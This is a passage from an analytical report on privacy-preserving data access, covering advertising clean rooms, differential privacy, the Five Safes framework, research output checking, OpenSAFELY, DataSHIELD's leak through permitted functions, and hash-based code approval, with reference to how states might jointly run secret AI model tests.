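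Owners can also skip the review and approve an analyst instead. According to AWS's *Allowed analyses*, this permits all current and future queries from that analyst's account, in every collaboration that includes both the account and the table. This saves work for companies that have dealt with each other for years and have terms of use to rely on. A state could hardly give a rival's engineers the same freedom to query its secret test questions.

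Two later additions limit what can happen after the parties have agreed. In October, AWS (2025) introduced budgets that limit how often anyone may analyse a table each day, week or month, or over its lifetime, although the owner can reset them at any time. In December, AWS (2025) added a procedure for changing an existing collaboration, such as by adding a member. Every member must approve the change, and the service keeps a history of requests.

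### Differential privacy

AWS's *Considerations and limitations* acknowledges that thresholds do not stop differencing. AWS tells data owners to assume that the analyst and the other data providers are working together to extract individual records. It recommends budgets and differential privacy, which adds random error to each answer.

Let D be a database and D′ the same database without one person's records. Let M be a randomised way of answering a query. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible answers,

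Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In other words, any answer is nearly as likely without Maria's records as with them, so an analyst who sees the answer learns little about her. The number ε, or epsilon, sets how close the two probabilities must be. If ε is 0.1, they can differ by at most about 11%. If it is 1, one can be up to 2.7 times the other.

In the coffee example, the clean room could first cap each customer's spending at $500, so that removing Maria changes the total by at most $500. If it allows ε = 0.5 for each query, it can then add noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale b is the cap divided by ε, or $1,000. The probability density of an error x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), so a shift of $500 in the true total changes the density of any given answer by a factor of at most e^(500/1,000), or e^0.5, which is the most the definition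 allows.

The standard deviation of this noise is about $1,414. The network might now receive $8,310 for the 60 subscribers and $6,150 for the 59. The difference is $2,160, more than eleven times what Maria spent.

If the network could repeat its questions without limit, it could average out most of the noise. With 1,000 answers to each question, it could estimate Maria's spending with a standard error of about $63. A privacy budget prevents this by limiting the sum of the ε values across all queries. A total budget of 2 allows four queries at 0.5 each, so the network could ask each question only twice. Averaging those answers would still leave a standard error of about $1,414.

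The loss of accuracy depends mostly on the size of the group. An error of $1,414 is about 20% of the $7,200 that the 60 subscribers spent. If 60,000 customers spent $7.2 million, the same error would be 0.02%. The cap also lowers the total, since a café owner who bought $3,000 of coffee counts as having spent $500. A business that depends on a few very large customers would get totals that were much too low, however many people it included.

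Noise mode in Ads Data Hub works similarly. According to Google's *Noise injection*, the system caps each user's contribution, adds up the capped figures and adds noise in proportion to the caps. It then makes a noisy count of the users in each row and drops rows where this count is too low. In Google's illustration, a campaign with 142 views is reported as having 182, an error of 28%, while another with 99 is reported as having 98. Google labels a result as highly affected when the scale of the noise exceeds 5% of the figure, and warns the analyst when many results are highly affected.

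Google also limits how often analysts can repeat a calculation in noise mode, even if they word it differently. But it turns off the difference checks, so rows no longer disappear for resembling old ones. This is probably a good trade for most advertisers, since they can plan around a known error more easily than around missing rows.

AWS lets owners set the total ε and the amount of noise per query, expressed as the number of users whose contributions the noise should hide. In a demonstration, AWS counted 3,227,643 customers in common between a coffee company and a television company. After one person's records were removed, the count was 3,227,604. The drop of 39 came almost entirely from noise, so an analyst could not tell whether that person had been in the data.

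The protection depends heavily on the settings. AWS's *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput* permits ε values from 1 to 20. At 20, e^ε is about 485 million, so the definition guarantees Maria almost nothing, although the noise may still protect her against a clumsy attack. AWS's *Differential privacy policy* also warns against renewing the budget every month for the same records, because there would then be no limit on what repeated queries could reveal about them. An owner can raise the budget at any time but cannot lower it once the analyst has started.

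A data owner using AWS cannot combine minimum thresholds with differential privacy. According to AWS, an analyst also cannot join tables from two providers that have both turned on differential privacy, and the party receiving results cannot use differential privacy on its own table. These restrictions suit an advertiser querying a publisher's data better than two parties that both need the same protection.

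Differential privacy is designed to hide facts about individuals but leave facts about groups visible. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) argues that this is a poor fit for advertising, where the group may be specific people on a company's mailing list. If a noisy result shows that most of them are in financial difficulty, the company can act on that without knowing any one person's details. The paper proposes another standard, attribute privacy, to account for such harms.

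The distinction matters for secret tests of AI models too. On a test of 200 questions, one question changes the number of correct answers by at most one. With ε = 0.5, the noise would have a standard deviation of 2.8 questions, or 1.4 percentage points, which is a small loss of precision for hiding the result on any single question. But if the data holder released separate scores for each subject, even with a lot of noise added, the model's owner would learn which subjects the test covered. A state might consider its list of subjects more sensitive than any one question.

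### Tests of leakage

A student project tried to measure how easily someone could identify people in data from Ads Data Hub. *Risk Assessments and Measurements of Privacy Leaks within Google's Ads Data Hub*, by Fuentes, Aggarwal and colleagues, looked for the smallest combinations of attributes that single out one row of a table. In its example of nine people, only one lives in China, so country alone identifies that person. Another person shares each attribute with somebody else and can be identified only by age, gender, country and language together.

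They ran four trials and scored each by the average number of attributes an attacker would have to learn to complete an identifying combination.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in the table | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rows with an identifying combination | 54.5% | 0.4% | 77.5% | 85.5% |
| Average score | 2.41 | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.99 |

The second trial had more attributes than the first but almost no identifiable rows, so the number of attributes is a poor guide to risk. In their poster, Fuentes and colleagues do not report the size of the datasets or whether Google's thresholds had already removed small groups, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much Ads Data Hub leaks in practice. They do show why a reviewer should check combinations of ordinary attributes as well as obvious identifiers such as names.

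*DeSIA* (2025) introduced an attack that infers a person's private attributes from a fixed set of published aggregate statistics, without the attacker choosing the queries. It strongly outperformed earlier attacks that try to reconstruct the whole dataset, and could also infer whether someone was in the data. The paper concludes that even a small number of statistics can be vulnerable, and recommends both formal privacy methods and practical tests before release. A data owner therefore cannot make the combined answers safe just by approving a few harmless-looking query templates in advance.

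The publisher can also be the attacker. *PrivacyGo* (2025) examines protocols that match two customer lists and reveal only how many people appear on both. A publisher can use these counts to infer which of its users saw an advertisement and did not buy. The advertiser may regard that information as a business secret, even if nobody leaks a name. *PrivacyGo* proposes adding dummy identifiers to the lists so that the true size of the overlap is uncertain.

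### The regulator's criticism and the industry's reply

In November 2024 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, warned in a post that most clean room services do not protect privacy by default. Services often start by giving both parties full access to all the data, and companies have to set up each restriction, so a single wrong setting can expose everything. The staff added that clean rooms create another place from which data can leak, and make it easier for companies that distrust each other to trade in personal information. A company that discloses data illegally is just as liable if it does so through a clean room.

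The staff did not name any products, and their criticism only partly fits the two large services. Google applies its thresholds to every advertiser. AWS refuses all queries until an owner sets a rule, so its default is no access. After that, many restrictions are optional. According to AWS's *AccessBudget*, use of a table is unlimited unless the owner sets a budget, and AWS lets queries filter on almost any column unless the owner restricts this. An inexperienced owner could easily set a threshold and assume that this is enough to prevent differencing.

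AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners* collected the industry's replies. Matt Karasick of the clean room company LiveRamp agreed that a clean room guarantees nothing by itself, but said that a properly used one leaves an audit trail to prove that the rules were enforced. He also objected to the idea that clean rooms share data, saying their purpose is to avoid doing so. Lauren Wetzel, chief executive of competitor InfoSum, said that a true clean room has privacy technology on by default and that many products are wrongly called clean rooms.

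Karasick's objection is hard to reconcile with list rules, which output a list of individual customers. An audit trail also helps only if somebody reads it, and it may record a differencing attack as two permitted queries. Wetzel gives a better answer but concedes much of the FTC staff's point about products that buyers know as clean rooms. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer group that had urged the FTC to investigate, went further and called clean rooms a tactic for persuading uninformed regulators that companies protect privacy and have consent.

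The post was a warning by staff, and no FTC case specifically about a clean room appears to have followed by December 2026. The industry has meanwhile worked on standards, mainly for exchanging data. IAB Tech Lab (2024), which sets technical standards for digital advertising, introduced a protocol for matching customer lists between different clean rooms. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab sets September 4 deadline for comment* (2026) describes the group's 2026 draft guidelines, which adapt an existing format for reporting purchases and other events so that it works with clean rooms. These standards help companies connect their systems, but they do not address how much an analyst can learn by combining the answers to many queries.

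*Less permission, more math* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the advertising trade body IAB Europe wants regulators to treat the use of privacy-enhancing technologies as a mitigating factor when they set fines under the EU's data protection law. There is a reasonable case for this if it encourages companies to add noise and limit queries. But a regulator would have to examine the settings before reducing a fine, because a company can still call its service a clean room when it has a threshold of two and no limit on queries.

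## Research data centres: the Five Safes and human output checking

Statistics offices hold tax, school and employment records on whole populations. An economist studying low pay needs the records of individual workers, because published tables average away the differences between them. A research data centre lets outside researchers analyse such records in a controlled environment and take away only the results that its staff have checked. Advertising clean rooms use software for this check.

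The Secure Research Service at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is one of the country's largest research data centres. The ONS counted 868 current projects there in July 2026. ADR UK, a partnership that funds research on government data, reports in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) that more than 6,000 people are accredited and about 1,900 of them are working on a project at any time. These researchers can see the records and have no secrets of their own to protect from the centre, unlike a company testing its algorithm in an enclave.

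### Five questions about access

In 2003 the ONS needed a simple way to describe the controls at its new research laboratory, and its staff divided them into four topics. They added a fifth a few years later. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016), in *Five Safes*, the most widely cited description of the framework, credit its name to an unknown New Zealander who typed "felix ritchie Five Safes" into Google. Each "safe" stands for a question:

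1. Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
2. Safe people: will the researchers use the data properly?
3. Safe data: could the records themselves identify someone?
4. Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use?
5. Safe outputs: could the results disclose anything confidential?

For the first question, the ONS has researchers submit their aims, methods and a list of the data they need. Its staff check that the project is feasible, its ethics centre assesses it, and the owners of the data, often other government departments, decide whether to allow it. The UK Statistics Authority then accredits the project. The ONS reported that approval took 56 working days on average in the year to September 2026, including the time researchers spent answering queries. Researchers then waited another 33 working days on average for the data, although the median wait was 17.

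Researchers need accreditation too. The ONS accepts people who have a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or three years' experience of quantitative research. Applicants take a free course, pass a test and sign a declaration that they will protect the data. Accreditation lasts five years, and the ONS normally lists accredited researchers on a public register. Someone with less experience can work under an accredited colleague who accepts responsibility for any breach.

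Desai and colleagues report that most misuse of data by academics comes from mistakes, and most of the rest from researchers who ignore a rule because it is inconvenient. They find no evidence that job titles or long publication lists predict good behaviour. In their experience, researchers take the loss of access or funding much more seriously than the threat of prosecution, which statistics offices hardly ever carry out. Losing access deters researchers because they need the data for their careers, but a government that wanted to read a rival's test questions would lose little if the rival banned a few of its engineers.

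The ONS removes names and other direct identifiers before researchers see the records. The remaining details could still identify someone with an unusual job in a small town, so the ONS also restricts where researchers can use the data. They can use the most sensitive datasets only in ONS safe rooms in Titchfield and Newport or in secure booths elsewhere. They can open others from an approved office, and some from home. The whole project must follow the access rules for its most restricted dataset.

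The last control is a check on everything that leaves the secure environment. *SOAR*, a project description from DARE UK, a programme that develops infrastructure for research on sensitive data, states that two people independently review every output from the ONS service.

### Why the five are judged together

Desai and colleagues want decision-makers to take each question separately, assuming for the moment that the other four controls are in order. Whether a study of a disease is ethical should not depend on the locks at the research centre. But they judge the answers as a set, since a strong control in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, illustrate this with three ways of releasing the same dataset:

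| | Open data | Licensed download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | No control | Online application | Application reviewed by a person |
| People | No control | Licence | Compulsory training |
| Settings | No control | Online guidance | Isolated environment |
| Outputs | No control | No control | Manual review of all outputs |
| Data | Full anonymisation | Little detail, for example on geography | Direct identifiers removed |

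Anyone can download open data for any purpose, so all the protection has to be in the data. In a secure facility, the data can stay detailed because the other four controls are strict. In *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, Ritchie and Tava therefore suggest choosing the project first and deciding how detailed the data should be last.

A state could do less to protect secret AI tests by removing sensitive details. A statistics office can replace an exact age with a ten-year band and still have useful data, but removing the sensitive parts of a test question changes the test. The state would have to rely almost entirely on the other four controls, which cover projects, people, settings and outputs.

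### Criticisms and replies

Besides office procedure, the framework has influenced laws such as the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 and a 2022 Australian law on sharing government data. While the Australian law was still a bill, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) argued in *Not fit for Purpose* that the framework was a poor basis for decisions about sharing data.

Culnane and colleagues also object that nobody has defined how safe is safe enough. An organisation can declare its data safe without measuring anything, and the Five Safes framework gives it no reason to prefer differential privacy, with its mathematical guarantee, to a weaker method. Green and Ritchie reply that the critics treat "safe" as an absolute standard when it was always meant as a scale. This is not quite fair, because Culnane and colleagues also describe safety as a scale and complain that the scale is undefined.

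Green and Ritchie argue more convincingly that no objective scale exists. Software can calculate the risk of identifying someone to many decimal places, but the result depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows, how much time they have and what other statistics will appear later. Green and Ritchie would use such figures as supporting evidence for a judgement. That is reasonable, but an outsider would find it hard to tell a careful judgement from a careless one. They describe one UK government organisation's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" as meaningless.

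Culnane and colleagues also object to the idea that the safes can compensate for one another. One supporter had compared the safes to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, but Culnane and colleagues compare them to a house of cards. A dishonest researcher can describe a harmless project and then do something else, or work from home and record the screen. Even in a locked room, a researcher can memorise a few facts about one person. Most of the other controls therefore depend on trusting people, and they point out that intelligence agencies vet their staff far more thoroughly and are still sometimes betrayed.

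Green and Ritchie accept that the controls affect one another. For example, good training makes the computer system's controls work better, and a convenient system makes researchers less tempted to break rules. The equaliser is probably the more accurate image for honest researchers who sometimes make mistakes, and the house of cards for a hostile government. Test questions are also easier to steal than data, because a photograph of a test question gives away the whole question, whereas a photograph of one screen of records with the names removed may identify nobody.

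The third objection is that the framework treats risk as fixed when it changes over time. A harmless table can become revealing when someone publishes a related dataset. The Australian Computer Society has proposed extra safes, including a "safe lifecycle" to cover such changes. Green and Ritchie prefer to handle these changes under the existing five, since more categories would overlap and blur the questions. The framework does not settle whether anyone is responsible for reassessing the risk, which seems more important than the number of categories. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) also identifies ambiguities in the framework, but describes it as useful specialised guidance for statistics offices.

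### From request to release

Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for research data centres, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researcher finishes an analysis, chooses the results to take out and submits them with any information the checker needs, such as the number of people behind each figure.
2. A first checker looks for anything that might disclose confidential information.
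3. A second checker reviews the same results, either at the same time or after the first has passed them.
4. The centre releases the results, releases some of them, or returns them with an explanation.
5. If necessary, the researcher corrects the results and submits them again.

Some centres check results once for sharing with colleagues and again before publication. Green and colleagues recommend a single check. The ONS moved to a single level of clearance in June 2024, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). Green and colleagues also recommend submitting only the statistics, because a checker who receives a whole paper has to search through pages of irrelevant text. However, researchers may then submit several versions of the same table, which creates a risk of differencing.

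According to the guide, checkers should look only for breaches of confidentiality and leave the quality of the research to the researcher. This is harder when the data come from a government department that may not like the findings. Some departments ask to see results before release. Green and colleagues advise centres to treat the department's opinion as advice where they can, and to ask exactly what the department is checking for. In a test between states, a government that could see its model's score before agreeing to release it would have a reason to find a confidentiality problem if the score was bad.

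The procedure also assumes that researchers do not falsify results or hide data in the files they submit, an assumption that Green and colleagues consider reasonable and well supported by evidence. A checker would probably miss data encoded in the last digits of a figure, like the patient's date of birth in the earlier example. Human checking therefore protects mainly against mistakes, which would not be enough between rival states.

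### Small counts and dominant firms

The simplest rule for a table is a minimum count. The ONS normally uses 10, which it considers high enough to protect people in a range of datasets and easy for staff to check. A dataset's owner can set a higher or lower number. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) also uses a minimum of 10 for most counts of pupils and teachers but normally allows zeros.

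Deleting a small number from a table does not always hide it. Suppose a table shows how many pupils at three schools received a certain kind of help: 40, 23 and 4, with a total of 67. If the researcher deletes the 4, a reader can recover it by subtracting 40 and 23 from 67. The department's general rule is to reduce the total to 63, the sum of the remaining figures. For data on children in need of social services, researchers may instead have to keep the total and also delete the next smallest figure, 23. A reader would then know only that the two missing numbers add up to 27.

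Totals of money need a different test, since one large firm can account for most of a total even when many firms contribute to it. Suppose 12 firms in an industry have a combined turnover of £100 million. The largest has £80 million, the second £15 million, and the other ten share £5 million. The total passes a rule requiring at least 10 firms. But the second firm can subtract its own £15 million from the published total and learn that its largest rival has at most £85 million, which is within £5 million of the true figure.

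A dominance rule blocks such totals. In one common version, called the p% rule, T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions. The centre may release the total only if

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁.

The left-hand side is the smaller firms' combined contribution, which equals the error in the second firm's estimate of the largest firm's turnover. With p set at 10, that error must be at least 10% of £80 million, or £8 million. The smaller firms contribute only £5 million, so the total fails the test. The rule uses the second firm because it can make the best estimate. A firm with a turnover of £1 million could conclude only that the largest had at most £99 million. The researcher could combine the industry with a similar one and try again.

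Publishing the average instead of the total would not help if the table also gave the number of firms, because a reader could multiply the two to get the total. The rule also assumes that the second firm knows only its own turnover. If it knew roughly what the ten small firms sold, it could estimate the largest firm's turnover much more closely.

A dominance rule would also block the crudest version of the trick that AWS warns about, in which an analyst sets all but one or two salaries in a total to zero. The remainder would then be zero, so the total would fail the rule. Green and colleagues note, however, that some data providers do not use dominance rules.

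### Fixed rules or judgement

A centre can apply these rules strictly or use them as a starting point. Strict rules need little expertise and suit automatic systems, but they ignore context. If a table shows that all 30 pupils in a named class failed an examination, anyone who knows a pupil in the class learns that pupil's result, even though the count is well above 10. But a count of seven from a small national survey may reveal nothing if nobody can tell who took part.

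Under the alternative, which Desai and colleagues call principles-based checking, a checker can block a result that meets the rules or release one that breaks them. A researcher who wants an exception has to explain why the result is both safe and important. The ONS works this way, although it also needs the data owner's permission to release a count below the threshold. Green and colleagues argue that the two approaches differ less in practice than they appear to, because centres with supposedly fixed rules all make informal exceptions and do not say on what basis.

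Desai and colleagues recommend using judgement for research. They cite a finding that the first centre to use this approach had running costs about a tenth of those of comparable European centres and gave faster answers to more researchers. They admit that costs are difficult to compare between institutions, so the approach may not fully explain the differences.

Rival states would probably do better with fixed rules than with case-by-case judgement. Judgement depends on researchers and checkers sharing an aim and being able to settle doubtful cases by phone, whereas a rival would tend to see every refusal as bad faith. Desai and colleagues note that rules also simplify negotiations when a checker has to satisfy several data owners. But rules have to be very strict to be safe without judgement, so they would block some harmless results.

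### Delays, errors and semi-automatic checking

Manual checking is slow when many researchers want results at once. The ONS once had a standard of five working days, and the count restarted if the checker had a query. In a later newsletter, from before July 2025, the ONS asked researchers to allow at least 10, and clearance was averaging close to 15. At that rate, a researcher who needs three rounds of corrections could wait more than two months. Green and colleagues warn centres against responding to a backlog by promising a longer turnaround, because the work tends to expand to fill the time allowed.

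Much less is known about errors. Desai and colleagues describe accidental breaches as almost non-existent, but unnoticed breaches are not recorded. Harmless results that checkers wrongly block are also hard to count. Checkers have an incentive to block them, because people are more likely to blame a checker for a leak than for an unpublished table.

A second checker should reduce the number of missed problems. If each checker misses one problem in ten and they work independently, about one in 100 will get past both. If the second relies on the first, close to one in ten could get past both. Green and colleagues raise this concern about checking in sequence, but still recommend it because the second checker does not have to review results the first has rejected. They also suggest recording how often one checker catches what the other missed, which would give centres some evidence of their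 error rate.

Sorting the requests can also save time. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, classify outputs by how familiar they are. Junior staff or software can handle the routine outputs, called "runners", which leaves experienced checkers more time for the unusual cases.

SACRO is software for this routine work. Smith, Albashir and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, describe manual checking as a major bottleneck. When a researcher gives a command to produce a table, the software applies the centre's rules while it still has access to the underlying records, so it can count the people in each cell without relying on the researcher's numbers. It then accepts the table, accepts it after removing the cells that fail, rejects it, or records that the researcher has asked for an exception.

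A person still makes the final decision. The viewer shown in DARE UK's *SACRO* (2024) highlights the problem cells next to a recommendation, and the checker has to write a comment to override it. Green and colleagues expect the software to replace one of the two checkers for routine statistics, while people still judge exceptions. Such tools were not yet in operation when they wrote in October 2024. The ONS began a trial in March 2025, according to DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer*, and the UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* describes another pilot planned to run until October 2026.

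This arrangement could suit two states better than a human checker employed by one of them. Both could read the software's rules in advance and confirm by attestation that an enclave was running that software. They would still have to agree on who could grant exceptions, or agree to allow none.

### Trained models as outputs

A trained machine-learning model is much harder to clear than a table. A checker can see how many people each cell of a table describes, but a model may be a file of millions of numbers that have no obvious connection to anyone and yet contain individual records. Nearest neighbours, one of the simplest methods, makes predictions by comparing a new case with stored examples, so the model file includes the training data. A decision tree sorts people into groups through a series of questions, and a group with one member may reveal, for example, that person's salary. A checker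 could require a minimum number of people in each group. A neural network has no such groups to count, but it can also memorise unusual records.

GRAIMATTER, a publicly funded UK project, studied how research data centres could check trained models, and the SACRO project continued the work. Green and colleagues, summarising both projects, report that specialists broadly agree on which models are definitely safe and which are definitely unsafe, but that most models are likely to fall in between. The risk of a leak can be measured, but the measurements need expert interpretation, and nobody has settled what level of risk is acceptable. The projects also produced "safe wrappers", software that researchers can use during training to reduce the chance of a leak.

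The risk also depends on what happens to the model after training. If a centre keeps it on its own server and limits the number of predictions, an attacker has few chances to probe it, whereas someone with a copy can query it millions of times without anyone noticing. Green and colleagues therefore advise researchers to discuss both how they will build the model and how they will use it with the centre's specialists before training starts, though many centres have none and would have to borrow them.

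In a 2022 review cited by Green and Ritchie, Jefferson and colleagues concluded that AI models fit within the Five Safes, with ethical problems under projects, training under people and technical controls under outputs. A centre can use this to decide where to discuss each problem, but a checker deciding whether to clear a model must still judge how much leakage is too much. *SACRO* (2023) described the next step as extending the risk assessment to more complex models and types of data.

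In 2026 the ONS still avoids the problem by forbidding researchers to export model files. They may use machine learning inside the service if they take out only ordinary results, such as tables, charts, reports or code. The ONS also forbids them to import model files, so a company could not use the service to test a finished algorithm on government records.

A test between states would have to allow the algorithm to be imported, but only the score has to leave. If the algorithm owner could take the tested copy home, the data holder would have to verify that it had not been trained on the questions during the test, and no reliable check for this exists. It would be simpler to destroy the copy, since the owner still has the original.

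## Approving analysis code before it touches the data

Researchers at the ONS can look at individual records while they write their programs. In other systems, the analyst never sees the records, but sends a program to the computer that holds them and gets back only results. This lets the data holder control which programs run. A test between states would need something similar, because neither side could let the other's engineers browse its model or its questions.

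### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse the GP records of more than 99% of people in England. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed it with several partners during the COVID-19 pandemic. It runs in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, two companies that supply GPs with record systems. According to OpenSAFELY (2026), analysts at 30 organisations had used it for more than 200 projects by spring 2026. It accepted only COVID-19 studies until February 2026, when the Bennett Institute invited applications on other subjects (*OpenSAFELY news*, 2026).

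*OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) and the documentation from OpenSAFELY describe what happens once a project has approval:

1. The researcher writes a program and tests it on dummy data, which are randomly generated records with the same structure as the real ones.
2. The researcher stores the program on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and requests a run.
3. OpenSAFELY runs the program on the real records inside the data centre.
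4. The researcher looks at the resulting tables and graphs in a secure viewer called Airlock and asks to take some of them out.
5. Output checkers look for confidential information, confirm that the results fit the approved project and release those that pass.

The dummy data have no connection to any real patient, so a program written with them cannot contain patient details and the researcher can safely publish it. In an ordinary research data centre, someone has to check the code by hand first, because the researcher may have typed a result into a comment. But dummy data do not show how variables relate to one another in real patients, so researchers cannot use them to find out whether a study is feasible. Errors that appear only with the real records are also harder to fix.

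OpenSAFELY also restricts the first stage of every program, which extracts the records for the analysis. Researchers write this stage in a special query language that gives each patient a single row. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) gives the example of a patient with three prescriptions for atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The researcher can extract the first date, the last date and the number of prescriptions, but not a separate row for each prescription. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what they need, and others can review their choices more easily.

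A public log records every run. Researchers may keep their code private while they develop it, but they have to publish it with their results or within 12 months of first running it on real data, whichever comes first. Nab and colleagues found that all 59 completed papers indexed by January 2024 had shared their code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of medical research papers generally.

OpenSAFELY encourages code review without requiring it, so a program can run before anyone except its author has read it. Publishing code deters misuse because others may discover the misuse later. That is a reasonable deterrent for researchers with reputations to protect, but a state would need to prevent a rival from copying its test questions. Neither state would want to publish its code anyway.

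OpenSAFELY therefore relies heavily on the output check, and many outputs never leave Airlock, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). Researchers see their results in Airlock before the checkers do, so a program that disguised records as a table might show those records to its author even if the checkers later refused to release the table. In a test between states, the check would have to come before anyone on the receiving side saw the result.

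### DataSHIELD's list of permitted functions

DataSHIELD, a free software project that began in 2009, gives analysts much less freedom. A hospital installs it on a server that holds the hospital's records. Analysts send commands from their own computers and get answers immediately, but they can use only the functions DataSHIELD provides. When a command arrives, the server checks that the function is on the permitted list and that the command contains no forbidden characters. It then runs the function and checks the result before returning it.

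The main use is to analyse several hospitals' records together without pooling them. Suppose four hospitals want to know how age affects survival. The analyst's computer sends each hospital a first guess at the effect. Each hospital calculates how well the guess fits its own patients and returns a few summary numbers. The analyst's computer adds these up, improves the guess and sends it out again, repeating this until the estimate stops changing. In most cases the answer is mathematically identical to the one pooled records would give.

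The functions leave out results that would reveal individuals. For example, no command prints the data, and a regression does not return each patient's predicted value. *DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) also lists the numerical limits. By default, the server blocks any table with a cell that describes only one or two people. It also will not fit a model with more than 33 unknown parameters to 100 patients, because a model with nearly as many parameters as patients can reveal individual values. The hospital can change these limits, but analysts can only view them. The default minimum of three is well below the ONS's usual ten, and a hospital studying a rare disease may lower it to one, which removes the limit.

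Sources differ on who approves the functions. According to *dsLassoCov* (2024), every DataSHIELD function must go through an approval process that includes independent outside evaluation. But Avraam and colleagues, who include the software's developers, write that outside developers have contributed more than 20 packages of functions, that hospitals have to trust these contributors to have considered disclosure, and that a formal audit process is still being developed. Their account is probably more reliable, because it is more recent and less flattering to their own product.

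A fixed list also excludes new algorithms. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that DataSHIELD does not support algorithms added by its users. A company with a secret diagnostic model therefore could not simply submit it for testing.

The Personal Health Train, another system for analysing hospital data remotely, lets analysts send their own programs to hospitals. *PASTA-4-PHT* (2024) warns that hospitals run these programs as black boxes. A malicious program could copy records to an outside server or alter the hospital's data, and the fault might be in a library, ready-made code that the program relies on. The paper proposes an automated audit of each program because, as far as its authors know, the Personal Health Train has none.

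### Leaks through permitted functions

A list of approved functions is safe only if the functions are safe in combination. In 2022, researchers in Munich and Bonn using DataSHIELD for a COVID-19 project found that its functions were not. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, showed that a user could combine basic statistical functions to reconstruct the hidden records. They recovered the body mass index of 250 artificial patients almost exactly, using only functions that had passed DataSHIELD's disclosure limits.

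Adding random noise to the answers did not solve the problem, because repeated runs averaged it away. A privacy budget stopped the attack, but it also stopped ordinary research, because a single basic statistic about two variables used up the whole budget even with a lot of noise. Huth and colleagues found the same weakness in TensorFlow Federated, a tool for experimenting with federated learning, and built a proof of concept for several other platforms.

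The researchers told DataSHIELD's developers about their findings three weeks before releasing the study, and the two groups identified the risky functions together. DataSHIELD now blocks eight functions by default. After a further disclosure problem with the existing settings, *dsBase and dsBaseClient 6.3.4* (Wheater, August 2025) announced a stricter setting that blocks two more. The new version came out that September. These fixes address known attacks, but someone may still find another harmful combination of the remaining functions.

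Avraam, Burton and colleagues (2022) responded in *Statement* that the discovery did not materially change the protection of data in projects with strong access agreements. Such agreements forbid users to identify patients, and a user who breaks one can lose access to data or their job. Huth and colleagues argue that security should not depend on trusting the analyst, because hospitals that trusted the analyst that much could pool their records instead. Their argument is stronger, although agreements do make an attack less likely.

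The developers also rely on logs, which the hospital can search afterwards for the unusual pattern of commands left by an attack that takes many steps. But an attack that needs only one command looks like ordinary work. For example, an early function for handling categories would print every patient's value if the analyst applied it to a continuous measurement such as weight. The developers corrected the function, but the hospital could not have told from the logs whether an analyst had misused it deliberately or by mistake.

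In *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD*, Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues (2026) say they know of no malicious many-step attack. They suggest that a hospital could punish one by banning the user, or everyone at the user's institution. They also say DataSHIELD assumes participants are "honest-but-curious", meaning they follow the rules but may study whatever they receive. Epidemiologists mostly fit this description, and the lack of known attacks by them is weak evidence of what an intelligence agency would do with the same access.

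### Tying approval to a hash

Approval is worthless if someone can change the program afterwards. Fortanix, the security company that worked with UCSF on its enclave project, sells a product called Confidential Computing Manager that prevents this. Fortanix explains the procedure with a program that summarises patients' medical histories:

1. The algorithm owner builds the program and registers its fingerprint. This creates an approval task, which a user has to accept.
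2. The data holder encrypts the records and places the key in a key store.
3. A user draws a diagram that connects the program to its input data and to the place where the output will go, and asks everyone involved to approve it. A single refusal rejects it, and nobody can edit it once it has gone out for approval.
4. When everyone has agreed, the product computes a hash of the approved arrangement, including which data the program may use.
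5. When the program starts in its enclave, it receives a certificate containing this hash and the program's own fingerprint. The key store gives the decryption key only to a program with the right certificate.

If the algorithm owner changes the program after approval, its fingerprint no longer matches and the key store withholds the key. The key store also withholds the key if the owner connects the unchanged program to a different hospital's records, because that changes the hash of the arrangement. No one has to watch the computer as long as the enclave, the key store and Fortanix's software all work correctly.

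### What approval cannot establish

A matching hash proves that the program is the one people approved, but not that they understood it. Fortanix's procedure doesn't require the approvers to read the source code, so a hospital could approve a hash without knowing what the program does. AWS similarly leaves it to the data's owners to read analysis templates.

A hospital that reads the source code must also confirm that the registered program was built from it. The usual way is to build the program again and compare fingerprints, which works only if both builds use identical libraries. Fortanix's example for Amazon's cloud lists the libraries to install but doesn't specify versions for most of them. A hospital that repeated the build months later could get newer versions and a different fingerprint, even though nobody had cheated. OpenSAFELY avoids this by recording the exact software environment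 for each run and keeping old environments available. However, fixing the versions means that every security update needs a new approval.

Libraries are also where a reviewer is most likely to miss something. The analyst's own program may be only a hundred lines long but call libraries that contain hundreds of thousands of lines. Few hospitals could read all of that, and a hostile author would hide harmful code where reviewers were least likely to look.

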